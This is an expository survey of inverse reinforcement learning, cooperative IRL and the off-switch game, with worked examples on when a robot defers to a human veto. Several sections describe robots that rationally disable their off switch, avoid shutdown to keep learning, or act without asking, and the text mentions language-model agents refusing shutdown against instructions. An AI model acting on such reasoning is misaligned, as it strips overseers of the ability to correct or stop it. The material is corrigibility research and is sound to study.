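They also proved the first bound on how many demonstrations such a learner needs when the expert makes mistakes. The bound is extremely loose. For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, α = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ equal to 0.1, it comes to about 1.5 trillion. In their experiment on grids of this size, a version of the method that gave more weight to states its policy would often visit met the same standard after about 50 requests, each for a single action. Without the weighting, the method did no better than one that tried to learn the reward.

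The weighting helped because the agent could start in only two places, so much of the grid did not matter. On smaller grids where it could start anywhere, learning the reward and learning to act well required much the same requests.

These methods need a posterior that represents uncertainty accurately. When Bajgar and colleagues used AVRIL, whose posteriors are too narrow, to choose demonstrations on random grids, learning stalled after 10 requests. When they used QVIRL instead, the results nearly matched those from ValueWalk. In a simulated spacecraft landing, choosing the starting states with QVIRL worked substantially better than picking them at random.

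Observing the expert in different environments can remove the ambiguity that comes from reward shaping, which changing the starting state cannot do. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the transition probabilities under which the expert acts. A robotics laboratory could do this by changing the weight or friction of an object, which often takes less effort than recording another demonstration. The method first tries every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

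Villin and colleagues proved that, after the first phase, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the number of environments. In a new environment, some loss may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects, because the new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of the others could reveal.

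In an experiment with 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose mazes from the start performed as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through them did after 100. The two-phase method, which has the guarantee, took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the purely active one. The advantage of choosing depends on having varied environments, and it disappeared when they all revealed the same information.

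The active learner often picked mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares she could reach were equally good. She was a simulated agent who acted only to collect reward and did not try to teach the learner.

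## A robot whose reward is the human's unknown reward

Suppose a household robot watches a woman every morning, infers her reward function and adopts it as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) describes two flaws in this plan. The first is that if the woman wants coffee, the robot will want coffee for itself, when it should be making some for her. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximizing her reward and having it infer what that involves.

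The second flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the woman acts efficiently and ignores the robot, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where she keeps the spare coffee. A good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup under her guidance, even if the first attempts turned out badly. Plain IRL doesn't allow for this interaction, because the robot only watches.

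### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the human and the robot players in a game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. It has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, which both players can see
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depend on both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what the human wants and never changes
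- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share
- a distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with a state and θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the robot know P₀, which serves as the robot's prior. At each step, both act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the robot has to learn about θ from what the human does.

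The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. The human still has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to learn, because both get more reward when the robot is better informed. Later models of whether a robot would let a person switch it off also use this structure.

### One planner instead of two

A solution to the game is a pair of policies that together earn the highest expected reward. Such pairs are extremely hard to compute in cooperative games where each player has private information, because each player must allow for everything the other might have seen. In a CIRL game, however, the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

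Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact to replace the two players with one coordinator, who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for each possible θ. In a kitchen, the rule might be to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. The human takes the action listed for her own θ, and the coordinator learns something about what she wants from that action.

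The coordinator's task is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which a single agent cannot see part of the state and acts on a probability distribution over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every CIRL game has an equivalent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| states, one for each combination of a world state and a θ. Any pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in the POMDP that earns the same reward. It follows that in some optimal pair, the robot chooses actions using only the current state and its posterior over θ, while the human uses both of these and the true θ.

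If the human follows the Boltzmann model and ignores the robot, the robot's best response is to update its beliefs by Bayesian IRL, as Ramachandran and Amir described. If it then has to act without further information, it maximizes the posterior mean reward. Unlike in standard Bayesian IRL, the unknown reward is also the robot's own payoff. The robot therefore gains from learning about θ, and the human can choose her actions partly for their effect on the robot's posterior.

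### Assistants with a hidden goal

An assistant whose payoff was a user's unknown reward already existed. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a user with a goal, such as cooking a certain dish or finding a folder, and an assistant that sees her actions but not her goal. The paper developed work its authors had begun in 2007. The user and the assistant share one objective. After each action, the assistant updates the probability of every goal by Bayes' rule. It starts from a Boltzmann model of her choices and adjusts the model as it observes more of her behavior.

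The assistant can choose an action by computing each action's Q-value for every goal and averaging these values, weighted by the posterior. This shortcut treats the goal as if it would become known after one step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. Fern and colleagues added a limited search ahead for cases where gathering information matters. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares averaging with picking one goal at random from the posterior and pursuing it. Averaging was safer when the quickest route to one goal would put another out of reach, because it kept both likely goals reachable. In the one problem where the inferred goals were wrong, averaging failed and the random choice sometimes helped.

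Fern and colleagues tested their assistant with 12 graduate students, who had to fetch wood, food or gold from a grid of 49 squares and open a door before every move. The assistant tried to open the right door for them. Two versions cut the number of actions by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. The savings stayed near 50% even when people took roundabout routes.

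In this model, the user is part of the environment. She follows a fixed policy, so she never changes her behaviour to inform the assistant. CIRL's main advance over hidden-goal assistance was to let her do so.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a two-move game to show what this changes. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1.

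Suppose first that she makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It will learn nothing more before it acts, so it plans as if θ were 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 75, making 50 of each is worth 50, and making 90 paperclips is worth 15.

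A human who ignored the robot would instead make two staples whenever θ was below 1/2, two paperclips whenever it was above, and one of each only if θ was exactly 1/2. If she makes one of each, a robot that expects this will make 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and lead the robot to make 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. One of each is worth only 1, but the robot's 100 items are then worth 50, for a total of 51.

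The table shows the total reward for each of her options, without discounting.

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

One of each is best when 51 is at least as large as both alternatives, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's responses in the table are still its best ones when she follows this policy, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that expert demonstrations can be the wrong choice even when the robot expects them. Here the expected total rises only from 69 to 69.27, but a person who is almost indifferent gains nearly 5.

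### Showing and doing

The second test was a simulated robot on a grid. For the first half of the time, the human steered it from the middle of the grid. The robot then started again from a random place and acted on the reward it had inferred. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and the robot inferred the weights with maximum entropy IRL.

Because this method matches feature totals, a teacher can guide it by choosing a path whose totals resemble those it would expect from her true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the simulated teacher maximize

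w·φ(path) − η‖φ_w − φ(path)‖²,

where w holds her true weights, φ(path) the path's feature totals, and φ_w the totals the robot would expect under w. The number η sets how much reward she will give up in order to teach. In one example, the expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher visited both places with high rewards.

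With 500 randomly drawn rewards, teaching demonstrations led to significantly smaller losses than expert demonstrations, whether there were 3 features or 10. The inferred rewards were also closer to the true ones. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate rationality parameter α. With α near zero, the robot learns nothing. If α is very large, many rewards lead to exactly the same predicted path, so the teacher can't show the robot which one is hers.

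The teacher in this experiment knew exactly how the robot drew its inferences. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) studied real people, with 60 participants in each of two experiments. The first used a grid with three possible goals. Some participants only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. Arriving at a goal was enough to identify it, but the showing group still took paths that ruled out the other goals early. They did this on 1.82 of every 3 relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

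In the second experiment, some colours of tile were safe to cross and others cost points. Participants who were showing the task walked over several safe colours and often doubled back. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for participants who were only doing the task, but won about as many points. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the rewards better from the showers' paths than from the doers' paths, even though it assumed that nobody was teaching.

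### Cooking together

The coordinator's problem soon becomes too large to solve, because a rule for the human must specify an action for every θ. With three possible actions for her and six possible recipes, there are 3⁶, or 729, rules to consider at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided listing them. A plan for the robot specifies how it will respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so the program can compute her Q-values under that plan and find her best action for each θ directly. The method gives the same optimal solution, and with three recipes and two ingredients it cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved six in 0.31 seconds.

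The program can also replace the human's best action with a noisy choice, such as a Boltzmann choice, based on the same Q-values. The modeled human then makes mistakes but still takes into account what the robot will learn from her.

In one of the games they solved, a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, and soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. If the human wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, even though preparing bread would help. The robot knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so it infers from her waiting that she wants a sandwich.

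Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had compared this kind of solution with plain IRL in a similar kitchen with four recipes. With a noisy human whose α was 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time under CIRL and 46% under IRL. With α = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%. But both players behaved differently in the two conditions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the human's teaching from the effect of the robot expecting to be taught.

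Malik and colleagues varied the two separately. The table gives the percentage of correct meals for four recipes and three ingredients. A "lone expert" chooses actions as if the robot were not learning from her.

| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects a flawless teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a flawless lone expert | Robot expects a noisy lone expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
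| Flawless teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Flawless lone expert | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Noisy lone expert | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

Most of the improvement comes from the human's teaching. A robot that expected a flawless expert acting alone did as well with a teacher as a robot designed to be taught. A robot that expected a noisy expert acting alone, the usual assumption in Bayesian IRL, gained least from teaching.

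Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, who knew which of two virtual robots expected teaching. The CIRL robot's advantage was marginal across all the tasks and clear only with five recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred the CIRL robot. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots, which suggests that people may teach without being told that the robot is learning.

### Agreeing on a code

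The coordinator in the POMDP gives each player its part of a joint plan before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan and left open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

A game can have several such plans. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the button that matches the object seems natural, but the opposite code works just as well if both players use it. The paperclip game also has a reversed code, in which the human makes two paperclips to request staples. Its average reward is 68.3, slightly less than that of the ordinary code, but neither player can do better by abandoning it alone. If the human uses the ordinary code and the robot uses the reversed one, a human with θ = 0.1 who makes two staples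 gets 90 paperclips, for a total reward of 10.8 instead of 82.8.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that ordinary IRL can supply the shared starting point. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot each add one. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of 0.2.

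An IRL robot expects someone who wants the first shape to place her block at the side, and someone who wants the second to choose either position with equal probability. If she places it at the side, the probability of the first shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/3. The robot still thinks the second shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes sure of the second shape and completes it. She therefore cannot get the first shape whenever the robot's prior for it is below 1/3, even if the robot assumes that she never errs.

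Now suppose the human anticipates how an IRL robot would respond, including a small chance that it will make a mistake. If she wants the second shape, she should put her block on top, because this leaves the robot in less doubt. A block at the side then clearly signals the first shape, and a robot that reasons one step further will read it that way whatever its starting belief. The players reach the same code without discussing it because both start from how a lone expert would act, much as two people might both think of noon as an obvious time to meet.

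Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution when every goal gets its own signal and signalling does not reduce the reward. The paperclip game does not meet these conditions, since three actions cannot distinguish every value of θ, but one round still reaches its equilibrium. The human must also reason the way the robot expects. If one person in five wants the first shape, a robot that expects teaching succeeds every time with teachers but only 60% of the time with lone experts, because half of the lone experts who want the second shape place their block at the side and get the first. The IRL robot succeeds 80% of the time with either group.

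Critics had already objected that robots that expect teaching are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such robots give people more control. Both points hold in this example. A person who knows the code can get either shape from the robot that expects teaching, whereas one person in five can never get what she wants from the IRL robot.

### Assistants for Minecraft and conversation

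Recent systems mostly avoid the coordination problem by returning to a fixed model of the human. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft but isn't told what the house should look like. This game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier work had considered fewer than 20. Each correct block adds a point to the score, and each wrong one subtracts a point.

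A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next action, and uses these predictions to search ahead. It reduced the number of building actions a simulated human needed from 200 to 158 while completing more of the house.

The choice of human model was important. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. For their final assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. This model does not account for the assistant's beliefs when it plans, so any teaching it does must come from habits in the recordings.

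The assistant nevertheless helped real players, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. Actions would be messages, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the user's task was done.

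Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the game to language models without further training. Their assistant, REVOIR, generates several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and asks it only if the value of information exceeds the penalty for asking. It considers only one question at a time.

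In one test, the assistant planned household tasks, such as making an omelette, for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Language models simulated the users, so real people may be harder to help.

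Another test used ambiguous questions. In one version, the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, and in the other, the user could correct it. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods did not adapt in this way. REVOIR included the user's likely correction in the value of answering at once, so it could answer while still unsure.

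## When a posterior gives a robot reason to accept being switched off

A robot that maximizes a fixed reward usually collects more of it if nobody switches it off. This gives it a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents refused to shut down so that they could finish a task, in some cases against explicit instructions.

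In 2015, Soares and colleagues looked for a reward function that would make an agent accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. At best, their agent was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead asked whether uncertainty about the reward could give a robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone. They modelled the problem as a CIRL game with a single decision.

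### Act, wait or switch off

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for example by disabling the off switch and going ahead. Both players then receive U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives both players 0.
- It can wait, which means telling the human its plan and letting her decide. They receive U if she allows the action and 0 if she switches the robot off.

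A robot that plans for the posterior mean reward can ignore the rest of its uncertainty only if it will learn nothing more about the reward before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch breaks this condition, because the human's decision to press it is evidence about the reward.

Waiting for the human's decision can benefit the robot only if that decision depends on U, the value of the action. If the human allowed the action with a fixed probability p regardless of U, waiting would be worth p times the mean of U, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot therefore has no reason to leave itself open to a random shutdown, such as one caused by a lightning strike.

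Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than 0 or U, its average is never less than 0 or E[U]. The game's first theorem is that Δ is therefore never negative, and that waiting is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In that case, waiting avoids the losses that acting would risk and keeps the gains that switching off would give up.

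A robot that is certain of U gets no such benefit from waiting. If it is sure that U is 5, waiting for a rational human and acting at once are both worth 5. If she wrongly stops the action 1% of the time, waiting is worth only 4.95, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the general point that, to an agent that treats its goal as settled, human intervention is interference with no corrective value.

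Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Russell in which a robot, Rob, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, while asking a rational Alice first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Rob still has a reason to ask, but only a small one.

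### A veto on the toll road

After one observed trip, the robot in the toll road example assigns probability 0.766 to the road being worth +2 to the driver and 0.234 to it being worth −1. Suppose the robot proposes to take the toll road and lets her veto the plan. If she is rational, her veto is worth as much as a reliable answer to a question, so waiting for her decision adds 0.23 to the 1.30 the robot expects from acting immediately.

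But the robot learned from a driver who makes mistakes, and it has little reason to assume that she will make none when she decides on a veto. If she follows the Boltzmann model with α = 1 again, she allows the plan 88% of the time when the road is worth +2 and 27% of the time when it is worth −1. Waiting is then worth

0.766 × 0.881 × 2 − 0.234 × 0.269 × 1 = 1.287,

while acting at once is worth 1.298. The robot slightly prefers not to wait.

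A "no" gives the robot the same evidence as a trip on the free road, so the posterior mean is still +0.04. If the driver's answer were only advice, the robot would take the toll road anyway and lose nothing by listening. A binding veto makes it take the free road after every "no". This happens 26% of the time and loses an average of 0.04 each time, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.01.

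Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their theorem exactly analogous to the result that free information never has negative value. Neth shows that the analogy fails if the human can err, because a robot that defers can no longer keep to its original plan after the human says no. If the human is rational, the robot loses nothing by giving up that option, because it would want to stop anyway.

The table shows how the robot's incentive changes as it observes more trips on the toll road.

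| Trips observed | Acting at once | Waiting for a rational driver | Waiting for a driver with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.746 |
| One | 1.298 | 1.532 | 1.287 |
| Two | 1.744 | 1.829 | 1.588 |

Before it has seen any trips, the robot has a strong reason to wait even for a driver who makes mistakes. After one trip the decision is very close, and the robot would wait if her α for the veto were above about 1.03. After two trips, waiting for her would lower its expected reward by 0.16.

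The decision also depends on the scale of the candidate rewards. If the second candidate is again a value of −10 with an α of 0.1, waiting is worth 0.72 and the best choice without asking is worth 0, so the robot lets the driver decide.

### Which mistakes make waiting too costly?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

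Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a test that would work for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. If the robot expects acting to be better than switching off, it should act without asking when the expected loss from wrong vetoes is greater than the expected loss that right vetoes prevent. On the toll road, wrong vetoes lose 0.766 × 0.119 × 2 = 0.183 and right ones prevent a loss of 0.234 × 0.731 × 1 = 0.171, so the robot should act without asking.

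They conclude that the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average value of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. This is true if her chance of error depends only on the sign of U. But suppose an action is worth 1 or 9 with equal probability, and she wrongly stops it half the time when it is worth 1 and never when it is worth 9. Waiting is worth 4.75, but calculating it from the five numbers gives 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. The test therefore underestimates the value of waiting when the human takes more care over higher stakes.

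Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into standard game theory by modelling a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive, since people who make mistakes are not trying to make themselves worse off. But the calculation does not depend on this interpretation, because it uses only the probability of a wrong decision.

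Neth uses the hotel example to show that even a small chance of human error can make it better for Rob not to ask. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90, and Alice gives the wrong answer with the same probability ε whatever it is worth, then asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob should therefore book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

The limit is much less strict if Alice's errors follow the Boltzmann model. With α = 1, she would give the wrong answer about 1.4% of the time, but nearly all her mistakes would concern bookings worth close to zero. Asking would be worth 40.48, so Rob would still ask. But Neth's reasons for expecting misleading answers include lying, self-deception and strategic behaviour, which can also affect important decisions. In a similar example, any error rate above zero would stop Rob from asking if he were confident enough that Alice wants the hotel.

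Neth accepts the reply that a robot should not defer to a person who is probably mistaken, provided the robot started with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was meant to help designers who cannot specify a person's preferences correctly, and they may find a prior over those preferences just as hard to specify. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot overconfident about such a plan might carry it out without asking.

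Neth also questions whether every agent would want to learn. The theorem about information assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and such agents sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent may doubt that it will update correctly.

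### The condition for normally distributed beliefs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for Δ when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It relies on a standard identity for normal distributions:

E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[dπ/dU].

If μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ gives

Δ = σ²E[dπ/dU] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]).

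The quantity in brackets is the probability that the human stops the robot from doing what it would otherwise have done. Call this event a correction, C. If μ is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, so a correction means that she lets it act. Both cases give the game's second theorem:

Δ = σ²E[dπ/dU] − |μ|Pr(C).

The second term is what the robot would lose on average if corrections happened at random. The first term is what it gains because corrections depend on U. In it, σ² measures how uncertain the robot is, and dπ/dU measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when its value rises slightly. Under the Boltzmann model, dπ/dU equals απ(1 − π), which is zero if she answers at random and close to zero if she is almost sure to give one particular answer. If dπ/dU is negative on average, so that she tends to stop better actions more often, the robot should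 not wait.

Agrawal and colleagues turned this into an exact rule for a Boltzmann human. The robot does at least as well by waiting if and only if

|μ| ≤ ασ²/2.

To see why, take a positive μ. Then Δ is minus the average of U(1 − π(U)), which equals

U × exp(−αU/2) / (exp(αU/2) + exp(−αU/2)).

Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(−αU/2) gives, up to a constant factor, another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of μ − ασ²/2. The remaining factor, U divided by the denominator, is an odd function of U, so its average is zero when the shifted mean is zero. Δ therefore changes sign at μ = ασ²/2. The rule for negative μ follows by symmetry.

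With α = 1 and a variance of 4, for example, a robot waits if it expects an action to be worth 1.5 and acts if it expects 2.5. The rule requires a normal distribution, an assumption Wängberg and colleagues consider unrealistic. This assumption can substantially change the minimum α at which the robot waits. That minimum is 1.03 for the toll road posterior but 1.61 for a normal belief with the same mean and variance.

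### More doubt, less use

Since a larger variance increases the incentive to wait, a designer might try to make a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this for a robot sold to many customers. The designer knows how U varies among them, and each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of her U. If the designer programs the robot to treat the signal as noisier than it is, the robot becomes more willing to wait.

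Too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. The average payoff was highest when the robot's variance matched that of the correct posterior. Raising the variance beyond that point increased the incentive to wait but lowered the payoff, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that knows little about a customer's preferences may defer to her reliably but propose the wrong things.

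A robot with too little doubt defers too rarely. In 1,000 simulations with different preferences, Benavoli and colleagues had a robot learn a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons between options, then decide whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that used only the peak of its posterior never deferred, because it treated its best guess as certain. Three methods that represented the uncertainty led to similar decisions, so a fairly rough approximation of the posterior may be enough. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty.

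They also considered a person who loses some utility with every message. A robot that is certain of her preferences then never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot defers only if her answer is worth more than the utility lost by asking for it.

### Errors the robot does not consider

The first theorem requires the robot to assign some probability to its action being harmful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows how a programming error can remove that possibility from the robot's calculations.

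In Carey's example, a plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the plan is worth either 2 or −50. The robot does not know θ but can learn about it from her instructions. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot thinks the plan is worth either 2 or 54. If the human tells this faulty robot to shut down, it may update its belief about θ, but it has no reason to stop because both values are positive.

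In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in these cases, which lowers her expected reward by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the others, so the robot does her more harm than good on average, whatever instructions she gives.

Carey then tries several fixes. If the robot's code forces it to obey a shutdown command, the human can get an expected reward of 0.9, but a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down. The designer could instead set that reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing, but then a gain of 0.01 from avoiding the button is enough to make the robot avoid it.

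The off-switch theorems are still correct under their assumptions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named misspecified models as a subject for future work. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. He therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. This still requires some part of the system to work correctly, but a much smaller part than the full prior and reward function.

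### What happens when the robot has finished learning?

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a further objection that applies when a robot's uncertainty works as intended. Suppose an AI has three candidate utility functions and is acting on the first when its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that the first candidate is wrong and gives the other two equal probability. If no compromise would do well under both, the AI may prefer to shut down and let people pursue what they want.

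But the robot might do better by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which candidate is right, and then acting on that one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. Their robot can learn about U only from the human's use of the switch, and a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

On the toll road, a robot that could watch the driver for long enough would become almost certain what the road was worth to her. If watching did not reduce the payoff, disabling the switch, watching and then choosing would be worth nearly 1.53. Waiting for a rational driver's veto is worth about the same, but waiting for the veto of a driver with α = 1 is worth only 1.287. A robot that expects to learn this much about such a driver therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now.

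Arbital points out that an AI would lose its reason to defer to people if its designers made it believe that it could learn nothing more from them. The AI has a reason to let people decide only if it thinks that their choices reflect the true utility function, and in that case it can learn from watching them.

Defenders of the approach reply that an AI that has learned what people want no longer needs to be switched off. This is right if the true reward is among the AI's candidates and its model of human choice is accurate. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but is unsure what that colour is. If all its candidate rewards favour paperclips, it can interpret a protest only as evidence about the colour.

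Arbital agrees that a prior guaranteed to lead to the right values would largely solve the problem, but argues that nobody knows how to write one. Both sides accept that the final outcome depends on the prior. The objection shows that uncertainty cannot guarantee that the off switch will keep working indefinitely. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that uncertainty makes a robot easier to correct while it is still learning, provided that its designers have included the relevant mistakes among its candidates. This protection also weakens if the robot plans far enough ahead.

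### More than one decision

In the original game, a robot that shuts down loses only the chance to take one action. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, extend the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes one action, and a rational human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is worse than doing nothing, but the other action might still prove useful in the remaining 99 rounds, so it takes no action that round and stays on.

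They fix this by letting the human give a third answer, that the robot should not take the action but should stay on. If she still chooses shutdown, a robot that believes she is rational has nothing to gain by refusing.

The repair does not help if the human makes mistakes, and people find long plans harder to judge than single actions. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked permission to pick up each mug would be almost useless. A commenter on the post adds that small steps can also be hard to judge, since nobody can tell what a message will do by approving its individual bits. Freedman and Gleave also note that their robots usually failed by pausing or asking for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had rejected.

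### When the robot knows something the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives each side some private information. In its main example, a robot has written code to delete files on a woman's computer. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the robot knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the payoff from running the code in each.

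| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the woman learns nothing about the code from its request. The average payoff from running the code is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The expected payoff of always waiting is 1.

They do better if the robot runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the robot asks, the woman knows the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which makes asking worth 2.5 on average. The overall expected payoff rises to 1.75. Even though both players are rational and want the same thing, they do best when the robot sometimes acts without giving her a chance to stop it.

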